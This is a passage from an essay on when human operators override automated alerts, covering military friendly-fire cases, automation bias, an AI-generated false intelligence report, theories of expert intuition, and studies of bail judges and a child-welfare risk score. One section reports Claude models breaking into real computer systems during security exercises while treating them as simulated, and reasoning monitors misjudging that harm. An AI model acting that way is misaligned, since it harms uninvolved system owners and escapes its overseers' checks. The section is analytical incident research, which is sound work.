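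In a more recent American case, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg were also expecting an attack, after months of missile fire at the Navy by Houthi forces in Yemen. In the Red Sea, the crew mistook American fighter jets for anti-ship missiles and fired two missiles at them. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that one missile hit and the other passed within a plane length or two of its target. A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed that one of the supposed missiles had a blue track, the colour for friendly forces, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the officer in charge of the watch still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

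### Patriot batteries, 2003

The US Army first designed the Patriot air-defence system to shoot down aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Pentagon spent $3 billion after the 1991 Gulf War to make it better at destroying ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three airmen. Fox News reports that another Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

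MIT Technology Review reports that a Patriot crew's computers classify each object the radar detects, predict where any missile will land, and show the results as icons on a screen. The system also sends aircraft coded queries that friendly planes should answer. An icon is an interpretation, like the word "launch" on Petrov's screen, and a crew has very little time to question it when a missile may be on its way.

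The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated the shootdowns. As SpaceNews reports, it found three main problems:

- The batteries had too much autonomy, and crews should have played a greater part in choosing targets.
- The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly.
- Nobody could bring together data from the Patriot's radar and the other sensors on the battlefield.

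Training made the first problem worse by teaching crews to trust the software. That habit makes sense during a heavy missile attack, when people cannot check every target.

Giving Patriot crews more authority to act independently would have been of limited help because, unlike NORAD's staff in 1979 and 1980, they could not check an alert against other sensors. A crew that saw a missile icon and got no reply to its coded query had few grounds for an override.

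The Patriots' record may also have encouraged trust. They appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, so a crew that approved each of the known shootdowns would have been right about four times in five. The board called the Patriot a "substantial success". But Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes a passage in which the board also wrote that the underlying deficiency was "not exactly a surprise", and that it was puzzled that no robust fix had ever followed.

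### What counts as automation bias

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, partly through experiments with pilots in flight simulators. They distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. Keating's definition of automation bias in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (2026) includes both.

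Keating also connects automation bias with a pattern in accident figures, in which errors fall overall as systems become more automated, but people cause a larger share of those that remain. This can happen without any bias, even if people are just as careful as before and trust the machines no more. Suppose machines cause 60 errors a year and people cause 40. If better machines cause only 10 and people still cause 40, the total falls from 100 to 50, while the human share rises from 40% to 80%.

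Accepting a false output counts as automation bias only if the person could have noticed evidence against it. The Patriot shootdowns only partly fit the term, because the crews lacked much of the evidence they needed. The Vincennes crew mostly made the opposite error, holding on to their own belief when a correct radar display contradicted it. A warning about automation bias could have made their judgement worse by encouraging them to trust the display even less.

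### The Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report wrongly described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* sets out CNN's account in more detail. An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot secret signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into an intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials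 looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered the mistake.

One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false", and CNN heard that the episode "almost started a war". All of this comes from four anonymous people, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes, and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. Several important facts are still unknown:

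- whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system
- whether it invented a connection, misread the manifest or drew a bad inference from unclear material
- what the ship was really carrying
- what made officials look again, and which piece of evidence changed their minds

Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, because the analyst had the source material and could have checked the chatbot's answer against it, but it is hard to be sure without knowing what the material showed. The analyst may also have been in a hurry. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure to produce reports quickly. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that CNN's sources also complained that the government had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, and that younger analysts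 were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that long before AI, bad intelligence officers left out how uncertain their information was and never asked where it came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the sources. The second use of the chatbot may have added to this problem. A standard report looks the same whether an expert has checked every line or a chatbot has written it, so the people who planned the boarding may have seen no reason to doubt it.

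Another case from the same war shows how little a final human check can do when the stored information is wrong. On the first day, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating writes that outdated data were the likely cause, though questions remain about the role of Maven, the Pentagon's AI command system. American forces struck 1,000 targets that day, an average of one every 86 seconds. It is hard to believe that each target got much fresh thought, even though many teams can review targets at once and in advance. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed the system to recheck the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target.

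Three senators called for inspectors general to investigate both the school strike and the aborted boarding. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* describes a late-October letter in which two House members cited the ship as an example of AI misuse. An official investigation could be especially useful if it established why somebody decided to check.

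### Models that did not doubt their instructions, 2026

AI models can also accept a false message even when they have evidence against it. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice target. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had given it access.

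These instructions were much like a false all-clear, an authoritative statement that nothing the model did could hurt anyone. They were not an alert, because no detector had measured anything. An operator who believes an all-clear too firmly will miss a real danger.

Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth, and the models failed in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real.
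- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. Most of its evidence suggested that it was, but the model concluded that it was using a complete replica. It later recognised its mistake and stopped at once.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's.

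To find out why the models behaved this way, the researchers restarted them partway through the incidents and changed the evidence. Stronger signs that the surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop seems to have been partly luck, because it usually carried on in the reruns. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

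The Mythos 5 result suggests that a false belief was only part of the problem. If a model becomes less sure that it is in a simulation but still acts the same way, it may be giving too little weight to the harm it would do if it were wrong. Anthropic calls this recklessness and distinguishes it from biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. In the terms used for operators, biased reasoning is a fault in using the available information. Recklessness is a fault in weighing the errors, so more evidence about the model's surroundings would do little to correct it.

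In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. Anthropic corrected this explanation in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models wrote. New monitors that read a model's reasoning made a similar mistake when Anthropic tested them. Mythos 5's arguments that it was in a simulation led them to classify its actions as causing no real harm, though they caught the other incidents.

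There is some evidence that newer models do better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test cannot show how they would behave in a real environment. Anthropic was also evaluating its own products, and the research group METR has begun an independent investigation.

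### What a learner would copy

The simplest way to teach a machine an operator's judgement is to show it the information the operator had and train it to predict the operator's decision. The machine then scores well when it agrees with the operator, whether or not the operator was right. If engineers trained it on the decisions made by Petrov and by the captain of the Vincennes, "report a malfunction" and "fire" would both count as correct answers.

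The crews of USS Sides and USS Vincennes made opposite decisions about the same airliner, so a program given only the flight data would have two conflicting answers to learn from. To predict both correctly, it would need information that differed between the ships, such as the stress of a gun battle. Adding that information would improve its predictions by teaching it to treat climbing airliners as attackers during a battle. Context that helps a program imitate operators can therefore make it worse at identifying aircraft.

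Engineers could train the program on what the plane turned out to be instead of what the crew did. Flight 655 would then be a useful example of a harmless aircraft that looked threatening to frightened people. Official approval would be a poor substitute for the outcome. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) opens with a memorandum in which the defence secretary directed that an administrative censure be withdrawn. A program trained on disciplinary records might classify the crew's actions as acceptable.

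Logs from the Patriot batteries would have a different weakness. When crews accept nearly every classification, their decisions mostly copy the software's output. A new program could match those decisions almost perfectly by reproducing the old software, including its mistakes about friendly aircraft. The match would look like successful learning, even though the program had learned nothing from the crews.

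The useful lesson from the Chinese ship would be the check that exposed the false report. A log might show only that commanders prepared a boarding and then cancelled it. A program trained on that log could learn to cancel boardings of Chinese ships, which would be a terrible rule. To learn when to go back to the source material, the program would need a record of what the officials examined and why, for this case and for many others in which the same check found nothing wrong.

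Written reasons could fill some of these gaps, but Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 suggests that they may not faithfully record how a decision was made. Explanations people give in hindsight have a similar problem. A program trained on such explanations could learn to produce convincing reasons for whatever it was already going to do.

One of Anthropic's experiments suggests a partial remedy. The researchers showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier part of the exercise. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the evidence came from a real system. A second judge who had seen only the altitude readings might have noticed that Flight 655 was climbing. But the same precaution would have deprived Petrov of his best argument, which relied on context. It would make more sense to have one judge read the measurements without the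 context, and to add the context afterwards to interpret them.

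## Theory: what expert intuition is and when it can be trusted

Petrov and the captain of the Vincennes both had to decide within minutes. Petrov was right and the captain was wrong, but a single outcome can't show whether a decision came from skill. Philosophers and psychologists have studied what skilled intuition consists of and when it can be trusted. Their work also helps answer an old argument that a machine could never learn it.

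### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with skills such as cycling and swimming. Most cyclists have no idea how they keep their balance, and some have a completely wrong idea, but they stay upright. Polanyi thought that many professional judgements work the same way. A medical student can learn the symptoms of every disease from a textbook and still need practice at the bedside to diagnose a patient.

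In Polanyi's explanation, a doctor pays attention to the illness and relies on many small signs without examining each one. Polanyi cites an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. People soon expected a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when asked which ones came before a shock.

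Polanyi's claim that "we can know more than we can tell" is weaker than it may sound. He accepted that researchers can study a skill and identify many of the movements in it. But people have the skill before anyone identifies these movements, and a list of them doesn't include the knack of combining them. A teacher can give examples, but the pupil has to work out what they have in common.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley and a well-known critic of AI, argued that experts do not follow rules at all, even unconsciously. Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, describes five stages of learning a skill, with driving as one example:

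- A novice follows rules that require no experience, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour.
- An advanced beginner also uses cues learned from examples, such as the sound of a straining engine.
- A competent driver on a bend works out from the speed and the road surface that the car is going too fast, then considers what to do.
- A proficient driver sees immediately that the car is going too fast, but still has to choose between braking and easing off the accelerator.
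- An expert slows down by the right amount without comparing the options.

In Dreyfus's account, an expert recognises a vast number of situations, each with its own response, and no longer uses the novice's rules. An expert who tries to state a rule will therefore give only a beginner's version of the skill. Dreyfus relies mostly on what skilled action feels like. This is weak evidence about how the brain produces it, because people could follow a rule without being aware of it. But he also notes that excellent chess players play almost as well when they take only five to ten seconds per move, which leaves little time for analysis.

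In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins argues that the term "tacit knowledge" covers three different things, which he calls relational, somatic and collective. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort, but have left unstated. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, like the rules of a language or the conventions of cycling in traffic.

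Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give an example of the relational kind. Scientists who tried to build an early type of gas laser from circuit diagrams would naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This kept one wire short, which was essential, but scientists could copy the habit without knowing why it mattered, and the explanation became widely known only later.

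Much of what the missile crews knew was at most relational, because someone could have written it down. A nurse's feel for a weak pulse is partly somatic, and the sense of what counts as odd behaviour on a particular ward is partly collective.

### How experts recognise a situation

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how the commanders of fire crews make good decisions with no time to weigh up alternatives. The researchers expected commanders to compare two options, but most considered only one. Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model, which Kahneman and Klein describe in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). It has four steps:

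1. The commander recognises a familiar pattern, drawing on more than a decade of real and imagined fires.
2. The pattern brings one plausible action to mind.
3. The commander imagines carrying it out in this particular fire and looks for problems.
4. If the action seems likely to work, the commander goes ahead. If it has a flaw, the commander changes it, or moves on to the next most plausible action if it is too hard to fix.

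The first two steps are intuitive, while the imagined test is deliberate. An operator who overrides an alert may go through similar steps. For example, a nurse might recognise the jagged trace of a loose sensor, think of reattaching it, and consider what would happen to the patient if the sensor were not the cause.

Kahneman and Klein endorse the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A nurse recognises that a baby is gravely ill in much the same way as someone recognises that a friend is tired.

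Researchers in Klein's tradition tested this idea with nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. The researchers asked them detailed questions about specific incidents and compiled a list of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers used them to build a training programme for new nurses.

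The nurses' knowledge was tacit when the interviews began, but much of it turned out to be relational. The example does not show their accuracy, because Kahneman and Klein give no figures for how often the nurses worried about healthy babies.

### When intuition deserves trust

As a young man in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He later called this unwarranted confidence the illusion of validity.

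Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition can be a real skill only if two conditions hold.

For expert intuition to be trustworthy, the environment must contain stable cues, which are signs reliably connected with what happens next. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses. A share price is different, because any public information that could predict it would already have changed the price. The cues don't have to make the outcome certain. Poker has cues that players can learn to use, for example, even though a good player still loses many hands.

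The person must have **prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback** on whether each judgement was right. Kahneman and Klein describe an early-twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which gave them the disease. Because they fell ill as he had predicted, his feedback seemed excellent, and he learned to trust a worthless hunch.

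Kahneman and Klein warn against judging an intuition by the expert's confidence in it, because skilled and mistaken intuitions can feel the same. They also think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and poor at others. For example, an auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills but bad at noticing signs of fraud.

When an environment has only weak cues, a simple formula often does better than a person. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas did better in 63 and people in 8, with no real difference in 65. One reason is that people may judge the same case differently on different days.

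The psychologist Lewis Goldberg demonstrated this by asking 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitting a simple formula to each clinician's answers. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. A program that learns from an operator will therefore copy the operator's consistent mistakes but can leave out the random ones. However, the clinicians saw only the test scores, so they could not use unrecorded information, which a formula of this sort would have missed.

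### A nurse, a security analyst and a missile-warning officer

Kahneman and Klein describe medicine as an environment of fairly high validity, and a ward nurse's work meets both conditions reasonably well. Many illnesses produce early signs, and a nurse who looks after the same patient for hours often sees whether a worry was justified. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 articles and found that knowing the patient is fundamental to such worry. Several studies it cites report that nurses often worry before any measurable change in vital signs. But the feedback is imperfect. If a worried nurse calls a doctor and the patient recovers, the treatment may have worked or the patient may never have been in danger. A nurse whose shift ends may never learn what happened.

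Kahneman and Klein do not discuss security analysts, who check alerts about possible break-ins to computer networks, but their conditions suggest that analysts can learn to recognise common false alarms more reliably than real intrusions. Many false alarms have recurring causes, such as a nightly backup or an administrator's unusual login, and an analyst can often confirm the cause within minutes, so analysts should become good at recognising them. Real intrusions are much rarer, and attackers try to make them look like ordinary activity. Deception alone doesn't rule out skill, since poker players become skilled against opponents who try to deceive them. The bigger problem is that an analyst who wrongly dismisses an alert may not learn of the mistake for months, if ever. Staged attacks can provide some of the missing feedback if they resemble real ones.

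A missile-warning officer gets a lot of practice with false detections and none with real attacks. The officer could learn to recognise sunlight on clouds, but could never find out whether the same instinct would dismiss real missiles. Exercises can't provide this feedback, because a simulated attack reflects its designers' assumptions. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, we can't justifiably call the officer's intuition about attacks a trained skill.

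Petrov's suspicion of an alert that passed every check is a partial exception, because his work on Oko's software may have given him practice with feedback. His argument that a real attack would involve more than five missiles needed no such practice, and others can judge it without trusting his intuition.

### Can a machine learn what nobody can state?

Polanyi's and Dreyfus's ideas suggest a simple argument against machine intuition. Operators rely on knowledge they cannot state, and a machine can only be given knowledge that someone has stated, so no machine can have this knowledge.

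The second step fairly described AI in the 1980s, when programmers interviewed experts and turned their answers into rules, but it is false of systems that learn from examples. A neural network is a program with many adjustable connections, and training changes them gradually until the program's answers match the examples. Nobody has to write down what the examples have in common. Dreyfus accepted this in 2002, writing that such networks show how past experience can guide action without stored rules.

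Chess has provided the clearest tests. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) recalls that Dreyfus wrongly predicted that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster. Collins partly defends him because the first programs to win calculated huge numbers of possible moves. Dreyfus was right that people play differently. But in 2024 researchers reported that a neural network trained on chess positions could play at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. This removes most of that defence, because picking a strong move directly from the position is the ability Dreyfus thought machines lacked. The result doesn't show that the network sees the board as a person does. Chess is also an unusually easy case, because the rules never change and a computer can play millions of games to learn from.

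A more recent system applies the same approach to many kinds of question. Ding, Jin and Ji (2026), in *Bongard*, describe a model that reads a situation, such as a contract or a web page, and gives a probability for each possible answer without writing out any reasoning. They trained it in three stages:

1. It learned from 27 million judgements with known or estimated answers.
2. It learned to recognise the same content in different forms. Before this stage, it answered only 44.8% of questions correctly when the researchers restated them as their logical opposites. Afterwards it answered 71.1%.
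3. It learned from the consequences of actions in 29 simulated environments, including games and businesses. Its accuracy on a fixed set of questions about such environments rose from 50.6% to 64.8%.

The finished model answered 78% of 23,900 test questions correctly and came fourth of 61 systems. It usually answers a short question in 36 milliseconds. These results show that direct judgement can be trained, and that feedback about outcomes can improve it, in tasks much more varied than chess. But Bongard's judgement is far from expert in some of these tasks. In the board game Othello, where it chose moves from a list of facts about each one, it won 24 of 32 games against a simple opponent but only 4 of 32 against a program that looked two moves ahead. Ding and colleagues note that they have not yet directly tested how well Bongard judges consequences in unfamiliar environments. Operators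 face this sort of problem when an alert has a cause nobody has seen before.

A machine may be able to learn a judgement even if operators can't explain it. But like Kahneman and Klein's experts, it needs stable cues and feedback about what really happened. The cues must also be in its data, and records of overrides often leave them out. A machine has a big advantage with rare illnesses, though not with missile attacks, because it can learn from the records of many hospitals, which contain more cases than any nurse would see in a lifetime.

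Dreyfus's second objection was that a network may extend what it has learned to new cases in ways its trainers never intended, because any set of examples has countless things in common. A network trained on past missile warnings might learn that a small number of missiles means a false alarm, and then dismiss a real attack that began with a single missile. Dreyfus thought people avoid such mistakes largely because they have similar brains, bodies and needs, which make the same things seem important to them. He thought a network without a body was overwhelmingly unlikely to classify situations as people do.

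Collins disagrees about the role of the body, arguing that people can acquire most of a community's understanding through conversation alone. He spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists without working as one, and he twice did well in tests where he had to pass for one. Language models have no body, yet they can often apply ordinary words to new situations much as people do. Dreyfus's warning that networks can learn unintended patterns is still a good reason to test a network on unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't prove that the network will fail.

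### Knowledge that belongs to a community

Collins objects that collective knowledge can't be fully captured in a set of examples because the community keeps changing it. People acquire it by taking part. The economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010) quotes a passage, apparently by Collins, according to which individuals only "borrow" such knowledge from society and the conventions of traffic are "unknowable to any entity but humans". Driverless taxis now carry passengers through several cities, which weakens that example, but the objection does not depend on it.

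Collins's best evidence comes from a survey of gravitational-wave physicists that closely resembles a study of overrides. He sent them a paper by a physics professor arguing that the standard type of detector was badly flawed. One physicist called it "professionally done", but the physicists dismissed it as fringe science without studying it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the paper repeatedly cited the same few people, and it read like other attacks on relativity. One of them admitted that this approach risked missing "an unknown Einstein".

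Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to each other in small, closed groups, which language models cannot join. But they concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources. This seems likely, because most of the physicists' reasons rest on things that are written down. For example, a program can look up an author's record or count how often a journal cites itself. Knowing when to make an exception is harder. Physicists took one surprising claim about detectors seriously partly because they already respected its author, Joe Weber.

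In the spring of 2025, Collins and Thorne asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them correctly said no. This shows that models can report what a scientific community has settled in writing. Collins and Thorne did not give the physicists' paper to a model, and their vaccine test provides little evidence about whether models can judge a claim that experts are still discussing among themselves.

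Access to current news answers part of the objection. Collins himself writes that neural networks can keep up with a changing society to the extent that the changes appear on the internet. The version of ChatGPT he discussed had stopped learning in 2021, but today's models can search the web. Such a model could have found out in 1960 that Khrushchev was in New York, or in 1983 that relations with Washington were dangerously bad. It could not have found out what Oko's engineers told each other about the system's faults. News also takes time to appear, and Petrov had only about ten minutes.

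It is also difficult for a model to learn whom to believe. Collins points out that a family or a research group limits what its newcomers hear, whereas a model learns from everyone on the internet, where unusual views can look like common ones. Developers try to correct this afterwards by training the model on human judgements about its answers. That can work for well-known controversies, but it is less likely to help a model identify which of two radar operators is usually right.

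Collins and Thorne think a model could one day sit in on experts' conversations and learn from them as Collins did. If so, machines could in principle acquire collective knowledge, and the obstacles are mostly access and training. They expect a model would still lack something, because Collins found that he did too. He had not had the general physics training that his colleagues completed before they specialised. In a hospital, a model that listened to nurses' end-of-shift handovers would hear about a faulty monitor or a patient who always looks pale. It would not hear what the nurses left unsaid, and nobody yet knows how much it could learn without looking after patients and answering for its mistakes.

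Learning from text can also give a model too much confidence in a familiar story. Collins and Thorne describe "overshadowing", in which a model gives the standard answer to a famous puzzle even when a changed detail makes that answer wrong. Newer models may do this less often. But Petrov's night is one of the most retold stories about nuclear weapons, and it always ends with a false alarm. A model trained on hundreds of versions might be too quick to dismiss the next report of five missiles.

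## Observed decisions: how often human overrides are right

Judges, child-protection workers and doctors override automated advice thousands of times a year, so their records can show how often those overrides are right. The best evidence comes from bail decisions in an American city, a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania and drug-safety alerts in hospitals.

In all these settings, the decision often determines whether anyone learns if it was right. Nobody finds out whether a defendant whom a judge kept in jail would have come back to court, or whether a patient would have been fine taking a drug that a doctor cancelled because of an alert.

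### Bail judges and a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 of these decisions, made by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges received two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for being arrested again. An algorithm calculated the scores by adding points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It recommended jail for defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of the total, and release for the rest. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

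By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct. This gives a clear standard for evaluating their decisions. But the researchers could observe misconduct only among the defendants whom the judges released. To find out how the algorithm would have done on its own, they also needed to know how much misconduct there would have been among defendants whom the judges jailed but the algorithm would have released.

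They solved this by using differences between judges:

1. The court ran day and night with judges on a rota, so among people arrested at about the same time, it was close to chance which judge each one got. The judges therefore saw similar mixes of defendants.
2. The researchers took all the defendants below a certain risk score. For each judge, they plotted the share released against the misconduct rate among those released.
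3. Some judges released almost everyone in this group, so their results came close to the misconduct rate of the whole group. The researchers drew a line through all the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%, to estimate what would have happened if everyone in the group had gone free.
4. They repeated this for a range of risk scores, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each possible release rate.

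They could then calculate the effect of each judge's discretion:

effect = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate separates their skill from their view of which error is worse. A judge who is more reluctant to jail people than the algorithm's designers were will override many recommendations to detain. If the judge ranks defendants by risk exactly as the algorithm does, the effect is still zero. It is positive only if the judge releases riskier people than the algorithm would have chosen, and negative if the judge releases safer ones.

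Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

It may seem odd that an experienced judge could do worse than chance, but the averages show how it can happen. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The estimate for all defendants, including those in jail, is only 14.7%. The rate among the jailed defendants, had they gone free, would therefore have been:

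(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) ÷ 0.17 = about 9%

On these figures, the people in jail posed less risk on average than those the judges released. The 9% is very rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points. The share of judges who did worse than chance is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much firmer. The share hardly changed when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and it rose to 95% when they compared the judges with a more sophisticated algorithm. But *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports a trial in which showing a judge a risk score did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made them less accurate.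 The results may differ because the scores and the judges differed, so the 90% figure may not hold for judges in general.

### What the better judges may have known

The other 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. This was probably not just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. Years of experience, politics and having a law degree made no clear difference. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

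The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report. The report contained facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as the details of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and any warnings from a court officer about threats to a witness or signs of mental illness. The researchers therefore had most of the information that the judges had.

The researchers first checked whether the better judges made better use of the algorithm's inputs, and found almost no difference. Both groups released similar shares of people at each risk score and gave similar weight to facts such as being on probation. They then trained a model on each group's decisions, using only the algorithm's inputs. Following either model would have led to almost identical misconduct rates, slightly higher than the algorithm's. But the better judges did better than the model of their own decisions, and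 the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

The weaker judges resemble the clinicians in Goldberg's study, who were less accurate than formulas fitted to their own answers because the formulas left out their random errors. The model missed something useful in the better judges' decisions. Because it had all the algorithm's inputs, the researchers infer that these judges were using other information.

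There is some direct evidence about what that information was. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people despite an officer's warning, although such warnings did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and the weaker ones gave more weight to race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

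However, these facts explain very little of the better judges' success. Their misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, but a model of their decisions that included the extra facts from the report had almost none of this advantage. These judges may have combined the facts in ways the model missed, or used details the researchers had not coded.

The better judges may also have changed what defendants did instead of predicting it better. They were 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs and alcohol, such as treatment, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If these measures kept people out of trouble, the judges would look like better forecasters than they were. The Georgia State advisers' records had the same weakness. Angelova and colleagues call their evidence about information suggestive. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges,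 also calls it suggestive and notes that the study included only 62 judges.

### A hotline with a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of possible child neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used county records about a family to score two risks from 1 to 20: that the authorities would remove a child from home, and that someone would report the child again. The tool displayed the higher score. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval.

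The tool had a fault. Some of its database queries wrongly returned zero, so parts of a family's history were missing from the calculation and the score on the screen was sometimes wrong. It would be unethical to show workers false scores on purpose, so the accident gave researchers a rare chance to see what they would do. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and decided. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but there were enough errors to study:

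- Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and to about 30% of the others.
- When the correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the workers were about equally likely to investigate whatever the screen showed, even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.
- Workers investigated 66% of all the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

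The workers handled scores that were too low much better than scores that were too high. More than half of the mistaken mandatory marks still led to an investigation, although many of those families also had fairly high correct scores. It makes sense that workers would be more careful about low scores, because a child can die if they fail to investigate real abuse.

The investigators' findings support the workers' decisions. In the 11-to-15 group, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. But these figures cover only the families the workers chose to investigate, and nobody knows how many of the rest needed help.

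The workers had information that the faulty score lacked. They knew the details of the call, which the tool never used, and they could look up the family's history in the county's database, which still showed the correct records. NORAD's staff similarly checked the satellite and radar data directly in 1979. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it also helped that the workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and they ask whether people hired later would do as well.

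The study doesn't show that anyone noticed the fault. Workers who decided from the call and the family's file, and paid little attention to the score, would have produced much the same results. But the workers did not ignore the tool altogether. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

The correct score is also an imperfect standard for judging the workers' decisions. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions of the tool no longer predict new reports, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse. Some of the workers' apparent mistakes in 2016 and 2017 may therefore have been good decisions.

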